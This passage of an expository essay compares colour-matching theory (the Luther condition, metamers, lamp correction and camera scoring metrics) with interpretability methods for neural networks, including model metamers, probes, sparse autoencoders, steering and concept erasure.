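where A is the feature vector of the reference and A′ is that of the changing image. At each step, a computer works out how the mismatch would respond to a small change in each pixel, then adjusts all the pixels in the directions that reduce it. The network's weights stay fixed. After 24,000 steps, the two feature vectors usually have a correlation close to 1. Later layers compute their features from the matched layer, so they match too, as does the network's label for the image. Earlier layers need not match.

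When lights are described at 31 wavelengths, a camera with three channels does not respond to 28 dimensions of difference between them. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a local version of this count, d − r, where d is the number of input values and r is the number of independent ways the features respond to small changes in them. ResNet-50 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and reduces them to 2,048 features before its output layer. Any image therefore has at least 148,480 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves those features almost the same. These directions can differ from one image to the next, unlike a camera's null space.

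A model can fail to respond to many directions of change in its input without being faulty, since the eye also fails to respond to most differences between spectra. The failure matters if people treat the differences the model misses as relevant.

### Dogs that look like noise

In a colour-matching experiment, the two halves of the field have to look identical. Feather and colleagues set an easier standard by requiring only that people put the metamer in the same category as the original. A person comparing two pictures can use any visible detail, including many that a network trained only to name objects doesn't need. But if people can't see a dog in the metamer of a dog, the network fails by either standard.

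The researchers used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories, such as bears, chairs and trucks. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patterned mask, and then clicked one of 16 category icons. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified about 89% of natural photographs correctly, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

In the first experiment, 22 people saw metamers from five networks trained on ImageNet. Metamers from early layers resembled the originals and were easy to recognise. Recognition fell at deeper layers and was close to chance at the last ones, although the networks still gave these images the same labels as the originals. Many looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. Recognition declined in the same way for five networks trained on larger datasets and four trained without labels.

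They also tested two networks trained to recognise speech. People heard two-second clips and picked the word spoken in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. Recognition again fell markedly for metamers from deeper layers, which sounded like noise.

These experiments extended *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019), which tested three image networks and five sound networks with 16 participants for each type. Three of the sound networks had learned to recognise 793 words, but people chose from 587. The results were similar, except that metamers from a sound network with random weights remained recognisable, unlike those from trained networks.

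That does not make the random network a better model of hearing. Feather and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that a model which only copied its input would pass this test, because its metamers would be identical to the originals. Passing therefore means little unless the network can also do the task.

Failing is more informative, but the features match only approximately, so a probe with very large weights might still distinguish the two inputs. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the reference and its features matched the reference's much more closely than the features of randomly paired natural inputs match each other. The small remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

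### What a probe misses

Alain and Bengio found that linear classifiers made fewer errors at deeper layers of ResNet-50, yet people find metamers from its deeper layers harder to recognise. These findings are compatible because the classifiers were only given photographs. A layer can separate photographs of dogs from photographs of cars and still give a patch of noise the same features as a photograph of a dog.

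Camera B in the earlier toy example had the same problem. A linear correction worked perfectly for lights whose second and third entries were equal. One such light is (1, 2, 2), which produces camera responses of (3, 2) and eye responses of (3, 4). A search over all lights might find (2, 1, 2), which produces the same camera responses but eye responses of (3, 3). The correction returns (3, 4) for both lights, so it is wrong for the second.

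Metamers therefore bring the test closer to the colour theorem, which concerns every possible light. But the search finds only some of the inputs a network confuses, and Feather and colleagues note that it may not sample them evenly, so finding no unrecognisable metamers would not prove that none exist.

Metamers also don't show whether a concept is linear in the features. The small network in the "exactly one feature is on" example had no metamers among its four inputs, yet it failed the linear test. We need metamers to find the individual inputs a network confuses, and probes to find the averages.

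A good linear fit to brain activity doesn't guarantee recognisable metamers either. Feather and colleagues compared 26 visual networks on a standard set of brain benchmarks, most of which measure how well a regression from the features predicts neurons' responses. After correction for multiple tests, none of the scores correlated significantly with how recognisable the networks' metamers were.

The method is harder to apply to text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that standard language models almost never give exactly the same features to two different prompts. Researchers could look for pairs that nearly match, but they would have to decide how similar the features must be to count as a match.

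### Partial improvements

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed too slightly for people to notice but that a network labels wrongly as a result. In adversarial training, researchers create such images throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. Feather and colleagues tested five vision networks trained this way, and people recognised their metamers more often than those of standard networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not make metamers easier to recognise.

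People still found metamers from the late layers harder to recognise than photographs. The scores may also overstate how closely these networks match human perception, because people can do better than chance on a 16-way choice even when an image is severely distorted.

Resistance to adversarial examples does not in itself seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network, were about equally resistant, but people recognised one version's metamers much more often. That version smooths its signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The benefit was mostly at intermediate layers, with little at the end of the network.

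### Matching several networks at once

Other networks also generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of various visual networks, people recognised most of the metamers that other networks recognised. Much of the failure to recognise metamers therefore comes from confusions specific to one network rather than from a general difference between networks and people.

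*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether inputs that match a reference in several networks at once, called ensemble metamers, are more recognisable. The method adjusts each image for ten steps to match the reference in one network, then for ten steps in the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. On average, other networks recognised 42% of the late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most of the paper's earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks worked well, but groups of standard transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise.

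Lukas and colleagues also describe the best images as recognisable to humans, but they did not test this with participants. Even if people can recognise them, the individual networks still have the confusions that Feather and colleagues found. The new images show what a larger network with all the group's features would confuse. Similarly, toy cameras A and B each confuse many pairs of lights, but no two different lights give the same readings on both. Combining networks may therefore be a good way to obtain features that meet the weak form, even if no single network does.

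One network's metamers may work for a second network even if the second network's do not work for the first. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, using 80 image networks from 15 families of related designs. For each of eight people, they fitted linear maps from each network's features to brain scans of two visual areas, which gave 1,280 models of brain activity. They then made 9,000 images, each designed so that every model in one family would predict nearly the same brain activity as for a target photograph.

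The researchers tested the images on other families using a scale on which 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs. The average difference was 0.09 for the family used to make an image and 0.41 for other families. Models fitted to the same brain scans can therefore differ considerably in which images they treat as equivalent. The pattern was nearly the same for different sets of photographs, and similar when the researchers tested the images on models of other people's brains.

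Images made with the VGG family preserved other families' predictions relatively well, but images made with other families did not preserve VGG's predictions. This may be because VGG makes most of the distinctions the others make and some of its own. Similarly, colours that match for people with normal colour vision also match for people who lack one cone type, but the reverse is not always true. Ono and colleagues caution that some families were harder to match or contained more models, which may explain part of the asymmetry. They did not show the images to people.

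### More natural confusions

A different kind of search finds confusions that look much more sensible. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference at one stage of a network but barely change the response of a single output unit, such as the one for "cup". A program generates a batch of images, measures the responses, and uses the best images to guide the next batch. Because this doesn't require access to the network's weights, the method could also work with recordings from living neurons.

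Maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it at a middle layer mostly changed texture and colour, and at a late layer it tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. People would also say "cup" for a cup seen from another side, so a network that does the same shares a human confusion.

The team asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. People recognised the images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 better than those from a standard one, but the gap narrowed with depth. They recognised the adversarially trained network's images best when the search changed pixels, and the standard network's images best when it changed a late layer.

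These results challenge the metamer experiments less than they may seem to. The program that generates the images was trained on natural pictures, so it tends not to produce noise. The search also preserves only one unit's response, while the responses of other units can change. Even that one response was only loosely preserved, falling by an average of 34% in one test. Networks evidently have many sensible confusions, but they can also have strange ones.

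### Differences that people miss

Camera B also made the opposite error, giving different readings for two lights that look the same to people. Adversarial examples cause the same kind of error in networks. A map fitted to the features can sometimes correct it, but the network's own output layer does not.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an image can change before people notice. The researchers altered photographs along directions taken from three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each direction changed a statistic that describes which features tend to be active together across the image. Participants briefly saw the original and the altered image, then saw one of them again and said which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and a wrong answer made it larger. The researchers used the answers to estimate the size of change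 that people detect about 71% of the time.

The table gives this threshold for images shown at two distances from where the participant was looking, in units of the statistic's standard deviation across 1,000 photographs.

| Layer | 4 degrees away | 12 degrees away |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50.7 | 70.8 |
| Intermediate | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.19 |

People missed very large changes in the first layer's statistics but noticed small changes in the late layer's. The units exaggerate this gap, because the chosen statistics account for different shares of the variation at each layer. But people were also least sensitive to changes based on the first layer when the difference between two images was measured in ordinary ways.

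The metamer experiments find the worst mismatch in late layers, which can lose distinctions that people make. This experiment tests for the opposite error and finds the worst mismatch in an early layer, which can keep distinctions that people do not notice. Extra distinctions count against the strong form of the criterion but need not violate the weak form. This experiment used eight participants and one network, so we can't infer from it how common this pattern is.

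### Stimuli that make models disagree

The previous section suggested asking people about triplets on which fitted models disagree. Kamao and colleagues describe an older, similar method called maximum differentiation competition, which constructs pairs of stimuli that make two models of perception disagree as much as possible. People's judgements of these pairs then show which model is closer to human perception.

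The toy cameras show why such pairs are useful. A linear correction works perfectly for both cameras on lights whose second and third entries are equal, so testing only these lights can't show which camera is better. But only camera A separates (2, 1, 1) from (1, 2, 1), so finding one person who sees a difference between those two lights is enough to choose camera A.

A related method uses eigen-distortions, the small changes to an image that a model is most and least sensitive to. If the model resembles human vision, people should easily notice the changes it is most sensitive to and have difficulty noticing the ones it is least sensitive to. Kamao and colleagues cite work by Berardino and others in which models that imitated the early visual system matched people's sensitivity better than standard convolutional networks did.

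These methods work well for comparing models, but they can't reveal a confusion that both models share. Two networks may respond to a patch of noise in the same way, even though a person would respond differently. Finding such cases still requires metamers of each network.

### Should failures on noise count?

If someone claims that a network's features are linear in human concepts for photographs of animals, a patch of noise with the features of a dog is not a counterexample, because it isn't a photograph of an animal. Similarly, a camera can satisfy the data-driven Luther condition if it fails only on spectra that are unlikely to occur. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsurprising when systems agree on natural images but differ on others, since training data leave a network's behaviour elsewhere largely undetermined.

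A network can also confuse images that don't look like noise. Feather and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers made small changes to an image from one class until its features matched those of an image from another. People informally shown such images still saw the original class. Feather and colleagues also made metamers for AlexNet using a method that favoured smoother images. People recognised these more often, but still much less often than photographs. Anyone who makes a claim about photographs therefore has to specify whether it includes deliberately altered ones.

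These failures may never matter to someone sorting a fixed collection of holiday pictures. They are more likely to matter to someone who uses a network to clean up a noisy recording, because a program that adjusts the sound to produce the right features may end up with a metamer. They also matter to scientists who want to explain human perception, since people respond to noise too, even if they only notice that it doesn't show a dog. In Neuroscience News, McDermott, the senior researcher on the 2023 study, calls such unnatural signals "very diagnostic" of what a model represents.

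A harder objection is that people might have strange confusions of their own. Nobody can check by making metamers for a person, because that would require detailed access to the brain's responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design made networks' confusions less peculiar, so a recognition system need not have so many. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people have few. The best standard would be how often one person recognises metamers made from another person's brain. Muzellec and Kar made a similar comparison between monkeys, using one's neurons to predict another's.

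## When is it not enough to know the span?

Mixing a camera's channels or a network's features with an invertible matrix doesn't change whether the camera passes the Luther test or what a linear probe can recover from the network. But the mixture does matter for some uses of colour readings other than matching lights.

### Correcting for a change of lamp

White paper looks white in daylight and under a yellowish bulb, although the light it reflects is different. A simple model of how the eye does this, named after the physiologist Johannes von Kries, scales each channel separately. A camera can do something similar by dividing each channel's reading by that channel's reading from a white patch under the same lamp.

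Suppose a camera has two channels, each responding to a different single wavelength. A leaf reflects 20% of the light at the first wavelength and 80% at the second. A new lamp then doubles the power at the first wavelength.

| Channel | White, old lamp | Leaf, old lamp | Leaf ÷ white | White, new lamp | Leaf, new lamp | Leaf ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wavelength | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
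| Second wavelength | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Scaling the single-wavelength channels gives the leaf the same colour under both lamps. If the camera had the sum in place of the first channel, it would have the same span and match the same lights, but the leaf's colour after scaling would change with the lamp. A full matrix could correct the readings in either case, but for a three-channel camera that means finding nine numbers for each lamp. Scaling needs only three, which one white patch supplies.

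Cones respond to broad, overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so scaling each cone type's response separately corrects only approximately for a change in lighting. Finlayson, Drew and Funt (1994) proved in *Color constancy* that the correction becomes exact if the responses are first combined into fixed mixtures. The proof assumes that every surface's reflectance is a mixture of two basic curves and every lamp's spectrum is a mixture of three.

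Because lamps vary in only three ways, the three readings from one basic surface determine the lamp. A matrix M, the same for every lamp, therefore converts the readings p from the first basic surface into the readings from the second. A surface made of a parts of the first and b parts of the second gives the readings

(aI + bM) p

Now choose new channels along the eigenvectors of M, so that M only scales each channel. The matrix aI + bM then also only scales each channel, whatever a and b are. In each new channel, the ratio between any two surfaces is the same under every lamp, so dividing by white removes the lamp's effect. (The new channels may involve complex numbers, but the result still holds.)

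Real lamps and surfaces vary in more ways than this. In simulations with human cone curves and 462 measured surface colours, scaling the new channels was much more accurate than scaling the cones, and nearly as accurate as the best full matrix except under the most extreme lamps. The new channels have narrower peaks than the cones, and the same three researchers named the technique in *Spectral sharpening* (1994). *Experiments in sensor sharpening for color constancy* reports large gains from sharpening for broad sensors, but little gain, and sometimes harm, for sensors that were already narrow.

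### When does each feature stand for one concept?

If a network's features are a linear mixture of concepts, the individual features may not mean anything on their own. Suppose one feature is size plus danger and another is size minus danger. A probe can recover both concepts exactly, but the first feature alone responds to both whales and wasps. Researchers who want to interpret a network one unit at a time need to know the axes as well as the span.

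Some units seem to respond to a single concept, such as a neuron in a human brain that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. Theorems that recover latent variables only up to a linear map don't explain this, so in *Complete or Sparse* Zhou and Klindt (2026) looked for conditions that would. They assume that the log-odds of an input's labels are linear in its latent variables, and count how many independent combinations of those variables affect the labels.

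| Conditions | What the best possible network learns |
|---|---|
| At least as many features as combinations | Features linear in the latent variables, apart from a part that does not affect the output |
| Fewer features than combinations | Generally non-linear features |
| As many features as latent variables, no negative values, and a preference for small features | One latent variable per feature |
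| Enough features, but fewer combinations than latent variables, with few variables active at once | Mixtures from which a non-linear method can recover each variable |

An example with two independent latent variables shows why the third row works. Both are never negative, usually small and occasionally large, and each has a mean and variance of 1. A feature that copies one of them has an average square of 2. A feature equal to 0.71 times their sum has the same variance but an average square of 3, so a preference for small features favours the copy. The difference between the two variables, scaled in the same way, has an average square of only 1, so the result also needs the constraint that features are never negative, which rules out the difference because it is sometimes negative.

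In simulations, every version of the network recovered the latent variables up to a linear map. Individual features matched individual variables only when the features were non-negative and the variables were sparse and non-negative. The match got much worse when the variables could be negative. This is a serious limitation because many concepts range between opposites, such as hot and cold. Also, few real networks will have exactly one feature per latent variable.

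Zhou and Klindt also tested a consequence of the theory on real systems. If some units have each captured a single latent variable, those units should have close counterparts in other networks. In all 12 comparisons among four image networks, units that scored as easier to interpret tended to have closer counterparts. The link was weaker in language models, and in comparisons of two macaques' neurons, the correlations of 0.16 and 0.14 were not statistically significant. The image results show that interpretable units recur across networks, but this could happen for reasons other than the one the theory gives.

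### More concepts than dimensions

A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose three concept scores measure how prominent a dog, a ball and snow are in a picture, and a layer has two features:

f₁ = dog − snow

f₂ = ball − snow

Both features are exactly linear in the three concepts, yet no linear probe can recover any of the concepts from them. A probe for snow must give 0 for an empty picture, a dog alone and a ball alone, which have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its constant and both its weights must therefore be 0, so it also gives 0 for snow alone, which has features (−1, −1) and should score 1.

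Without more information, a non-linear method fails too. A dog alone gives the same features as a picture with scores of 2 for dog, 1 for ball and 1 for snow. But if we know that no picture contains all three things, we can recover every score:

snow = the largest of 0, −f₁ and −f₂

dog = f₁ + snow

ball = f₂ + snow

This rule is non-linear because it takes the largest of three numbers. It works because the scores are sparse, meaning some of them are always zero.

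In general, if at most k concepts are active at once, different lists of scores always give different features when every non-zero vector in the null space has more than 2k non-zero entries. Two such lists differ in at most 2k entries, so their difference cannot be in the null space unless they are the same list. In the example, the null space consists of multiples of (1, 1, 1), which has three non-zero entries, so the condition guarantees recovery when only one concept is active. Recovery also works with two active concepts because the scores are never negative.

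*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many more dimensions a layer needs if concepts must be recovered with linear probes. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, the paper's formulas give about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language model's layer has 4,096. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. If real layers are similar, a network could fail the weak form of the criterion for many concepts that its features represent linearly.

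### Why probes fail on new combinations

Superposition can also make a probe look better than it is. The next table shows a case where a researcher has photographs of dogs with balls and of balls in snow, but none of dogs in snow.

| Picture | Dog, ball, snow | Features | Is f₁ positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a ball | 1, 1, 0 | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Ball in snow | 0, 1, 2 | (−2, −1) | No |
| Dog in snow (new) | 1, 0, 2 | (−1, −2) | No |

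On the available photographs, f₁ is positive exactly when there is a dog, so a linear classifier is always right, even on new photographs of the same kinds. But the classifier misses a dog in deep snow. The non-linear rule still works there, because it gives a snow score of 2 and a dog score of 1.

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier attempt to find such scores without being told the concepts. A decoder holds a dictionary W with one direction for each component, usually many more than the layer has features. An encoder, which is a set of weighted sums followed by a cut-off, turns the features f into a list of component values h. In a common version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

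‖f − Wh‖² + λ Σ |h_j|

where the second term favours lists with few active components. The researcher then looks at the inputs that activate each component and tries to name it.

Theory gives some reason to hope that the components are more than an arbitrary choice of axes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers features built from a dictionary in which every combination of up to K components occurs. It proves that any other dictionary that is efficient in size and description length must use at least 2K components for some input. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right dictionary.

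Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this in simulations where they knew the true dictionary and withheld some combinations of concepts from training. As an alternative to an encoder, they used sparse coding, which searches for the best sparse list separately for each input. With the true dictionary, sparse coding classified the withheld combinations with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 concepts. When the dictionary was learned from data, sparse coding reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe, but was less accurate than the probe with many more concepts.

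The sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a linear probe at any size, and more training data didn't close the gap. Keeping an autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its encoder with the search didn't help much either. The main problem was that the directions in the dictionaries were substantially wrong.

On Gemma-2-2B, a real language model, sparse coding averaged 95.8% across eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. These tasks did not withhold any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public test that does. The failure on new combinations is therefore well established in simulations but untested in real language models.

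In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) found that on artificial data, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true components while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real features, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when used to edit a model's behaviour. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct features well and seem interpretable without having found the right axes.

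### Readable but unused

If a camera that met the Luther condition perfectly were connected to a black-and-white printer, its readings would contain colour, but the prints would not depend on it. Similarly, a probe may read a concept from a layer even though later layers don't use it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that, in language models that use software tools, a probe scored 99% on a standard measure of detection but the model still failed to act.

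To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the features and run the rest of the network. In erasure, they remove the part of the features that carries the concept. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction v,

f′ = f + αv

and check whether the output changes as expected. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining steering with a probe, since the combination is a stricter test than either alone.

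A probe's weights may be the wrong direction to add to the features. Suppose one feature is an animal's danger plus the picture's brightness, and another is brightness alone. A probe reads danger by subtracting the second feature from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But making the animal more dangerous moves the features along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would have the same effect as making the animal two units more dangerous and the picture one unit darker. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the general point that a probe's weights correct for the other things that vary, while the difference between two groups' average features does not.

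Probes can also rely on directions that later layers barely respond to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions that most influence later layers. Steering improved substantially, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

### Erasing a concept

In the same example, trying to erase danger by removing everything along the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves it partly readable, because both features become brightness plus half of danger. LEACE, an erasure method from 2023, instead uses the probe to read danger and subtracts it along (1, 0), which leaves only brightness in both features.

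Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measurements for any subspace that supposedly holds a concept:

- Retention is how accurately a probe reads the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is how accurately a new probe reads it after the researcher removes the subspace.
- Purity is the error in reading another concept inside the subspace.
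- Interference is the error in reading that other concept after the removal.

They applied these to BERT, a language model, using short biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The table gives their results for gender.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Interference with profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 60.3% | 99.1% | 25.3% |
| Linear probe's direction | 99.3% | 98.7% | 25.5% |
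| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 26.5% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Although the probe's direction contains almost all the information about gender, removing it leaves almost all of that information in place. A researcher who removed it and saw no change in the model's output therefore could not conclude that the model doesn't use gender. LEACE removes much more of the information about gender and only slightly reduces the information about profession. Removing LEACE's profession subspace has a larger side effect, raising the error in reading gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

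Erasure can also fail on new cases. Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to find a speaker subspace in HuBERT, a speech model, from 40 people's voices. After they removed it, a probe could still identify 40 other speakers with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for guessing. When they used 1,172 speakers and removed 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, accuracy fell to 6.9%. But a probe could then identify about 70% of speech sounds from the removed subspace, so it was no longer specific to speakers.

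All these measurements use new probes rather than the models' own outputs, so they show whether an erasure worked. Researchers need to know this before they can use the erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept.

### Steering a gorilla recogniser

In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) tested the output of a version of DINOv3 trained to recognise individual gorillas in camera-trap photographs, without labels for sex or age. Linear probes scored 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age on gorillas that neither the network nor the probes had seen in training. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random pair correctly, such as a male above a female.

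The researchers then added the sex direction to a photograph's features at a middle layer, pushing them toward the opposite sex, and ran the remaining layers. They compared the result with stored photographs of other gorillas and took the most common identity among the five closest. At a moderate strength, 24% of the photographs switched from a same-sex match to an opposite-sex match. Random directions of the same strength switched fewer than 4%. Fewer than 1% of the steered photographs were unusually far from every stored one, so the network was still producing fairly normal features.

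Age was almost as easy to read but much harder to steer. Few matches changed until the push was strong enough to move many photographs outside the normal range, where a change means little. Nolting and colleagues found that gorillas of the same age group form tighter clusters, which may explain the difference. This intervention can't provide good evidence that the network uses age, though the network may still use it.

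The evidence for sex is much better, but it has limits. The researchers left out stored photographs of the same gorilla because these cluster so tightly that steering could not have changed the match. The experiment therefore shows that sex affects which other gorillas the network treats as similar, but not that sex often determines which gorilla it recognises. The direction may also include more than sex, since the probe relied partly on the infant in some pictures of nursing females.

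### Are features the right units?

Some interpretability researchers think it is a mistake to look for the right list of features. Suppose a layer distinguishes adult males, adult females, young males and young females. We could describe it with one axis for sex and one for age, or with a separate direction for each of the four kinds. Both descriptions can reproduce the features exactly. Which one is more useful depends on whether later layers treat sex and age separately or respond to each kind in its own way, and we can't learn that from the features alone.

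A readable description can even be wrong about the calculation. In a 2025 note in its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team warns that a replacement for part of a network may have readable components and small errors on familiar inputs but work by a different mechanism. For example, a table of 100 sums can replace an addition program when both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Every entry is readable and correct, but the table has no entry for 10 plus 3. Critics of feature lists would therefore start with the calculation and define features as the variables that make it simplest to describe.

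This is a strong objection to trying to understand a network by cataloguing its features, but a weaker one to a claim about a single concept. If a probe predicts the sex of new gorillas and steering changes the matches, both results hold regardless of which list of features we prefer.

Colour science had a similar problem. Matching experiments determine only the span, so scientists needed other evidence about the receptors to show that the eye's channels are the cone fundamentals rather than X, Y and Z. Researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network they have access to, but they still have to work out which combinations of its units the later layers use as separate quantities.

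## How should an imperfect match be scored?

If every camera fails the Luther condition, or every network fails its counterpart, the test doesn't show which one comes closest. A dermatologist or a paint maker still has to choose a camera, so colour scientists have proposed several scores for imperfect matches. Each score has a fault that can carry over to its counterpart for networks.

### The error of the best linear fit

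One approach is to satisfy the condition as nearly as possible and measure what is left over. With the camera's curves in Q and the human ones in X, as before, the score is

fit error = min over M of ‖QM − X‖²

which adds up the squared differences over all wavelengths and curves. The best matrix is M = (QᵀQ)⁻¹QᵀX, the usual least-squares answer.

Toy camera B has the sensors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first sensor matches the first human curve, e1 = (1, 1, 0), exactly. The closest linear combination of the two sensors to the second human curve, e2 = (0, 1, 1), is (0.5, 0.5, 1), which leaves a squared error of 0.5.

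However, the error depends on which human curves we choose. The curve 2e2 − e1, or (−1, 1, 2), is also in the eye's span, so e1 and this curve describe the eye just as well as e1 and e2 do. With this pair, the error is 2. Dividing by the total squared length of the human curves doesn't remove this dependence, because the result still rises from 12.5% to 25%.

Zhu and Finlayson (2020) note in *Designing a Color Filter via Optimization of Vora-Value* that a filter designed to minimise this error for the X, Y and Z curves differs from one designed for the cone fundamentals, although the two sets of curves have the same span.

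### Neugebauer's q factor

Neugebauer's q factor rates each sensor separately. Let c be a sensor's curve and P_X c the closest curve to it in the eye's span. Then

q = ‖P_X c‖² / ‖c‖²

which is 1 if the sensor lies in the eye's span and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. Camera B's sensors score 1 and 0.67.

A technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), points out that q is computed for each filter separately. A camera whose three sensors all matched the same human curve perfectly would get three perfect scores but could not record colour.

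Finlayson and Zhu object that q leaves out the matrix that corrects the readings afterwards. If we replace camera B's second sensor with the sum of both sensors, (1, 1, 1), its q rises from 0.67 to 0.89, but the camera records the same information as before.

### The Vora-Value

Vora and Trussell avoided both problems by comparing whole spans. For any spectrum, the matrix

P_Q = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ

gives the closest curve in the camera's span, and P_X does the same for the eye. The Vora-Value is

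ν = trace(P_Q P_X) / 3

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the toy cameras, we divide by 2 because the eye has only two receptors.

Zhu and Finlayson explain the score by imagining many random spectra. Find the closest curve to each spectrum in both spans, and measure the distance between the two curves. If the entries of the spectra are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance is

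trace(P_Q) + trace(P_X) − 2 trace(P_Q P_X) = 6(1 − ν)

The distance is zero when the spans coincide, so ν is then 1. It is 0 when the spans are perpendicular.

Finlayson and Zhu proved that the Vora-Value is also closely related to the fit error. Choose three perpendicular curves of length 1 that have the same span as the human curves, and put them in the columns of V. Then VVᵀ = P_X, and the fit error for these curves is

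‖(I − P_Q)V‖² = trace((I − P_Q)P_X) = 3 − 3ν

The Vora-Value is therefore the average share of these curves that the camera can reproduce. In the toy case, the perpendicular curves point along (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 2). Camera B reproduces all of the first and two thirds of the second, so its Vora-Value is 0.83.

The random spectra are also the score's weakness, because real spectra are mostly smooth. ISO notes that a camera with a low Vora-Value can still reproduce colours well, since the score does not depend on the surfaces people photograph.

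### The worst-fitted curve

An average can also hide a badly fitted curve. The simplest remedy is to report the worst one:

τ = min over human curves x of ‖P_Q x‖² / ‖x‖²

Camera B has a τ of 0.75 because it reproduces all of e1 but only three quarters of e2. Like the fit error, τ depends on which human curves we list.

| Score for camera B | Eye described by e1 and e2 | Eye described by e1 and 2e2 − e1 |
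|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the best linear fit | 0.5 | 2 |
| q factors of the two sensors | 1 and 0.67 | 1 and 0.67 |
| Vora-Value | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| τ | 0.75 | 0.67 |

We can avoid this by taking the minimum over every curve in the eye's span rather than over a list. For camera B, that minimum is 0.67, whichever pair we start with.

### Colour differences on sample surfaces

None of these scores tells a photographer whether anyone would notice the errors. For that, colour scientists convert each colour to a lightness L, a red–green value a and a yellow–blue value b, on scales meant to match perceived differences. The difference between the true colour and the camera's corrected colour is then

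ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

and the score is the average over a set of surfaces. A later formula, CIEDE2000, adjusts for places where these scales don't match perception well, and *Spectral Sensitivity Estimation Without a Camera* (2023) again takes a difference of 1 as the limit of what people notice.

The average depends heavily on which surfaces are tested. Dull colours, including those on a widely used test chart, have smooth spectra that ordinary cameras handle well. ISO's 2021 report therefore recommends adding strongly saturated colours, including narrow-band lights at six wavelengths where errors are likely to be large. The main standard, ISO (2012), warns that measurements from a chart are only as accurate as the match between the chart's spectra and the scene's.

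A matrix works equally well at any brightness, but Finlayson and Zhu point out that most non-linear corrections do not. Such a correction could have a low average error at the brightness used for fitting and a much higher one at another.

Measuring the sensor rather than the finished picture is also important. Imatest's *Algorithms and reference formulas* notes that many manufacturers deliberately make colours more pleasing, typically by increasing saturation. The 2012 standard applies to raw data because sensor errors in a finished picture are often impossible to tell from deliberate changes.

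### The ISO sensitivity metamerism index

The same standard includes an index that turns the average colour difference into a mark out of 100:

index = 100 − 5.5 × average ΔE

DXOMARK, a company that tests cameras, calculates the index from 18 coloured patches. According to its glossary entry *Color depth*, a score of 50 represents a moderate error, about the difference between daylight and fluorescent light. Single-lens reflex cameras usually score 75 to 85, which corresponds to an average difference of about 3 to 4.5, and phones score about 40. Very bad cameras can have negative scores.

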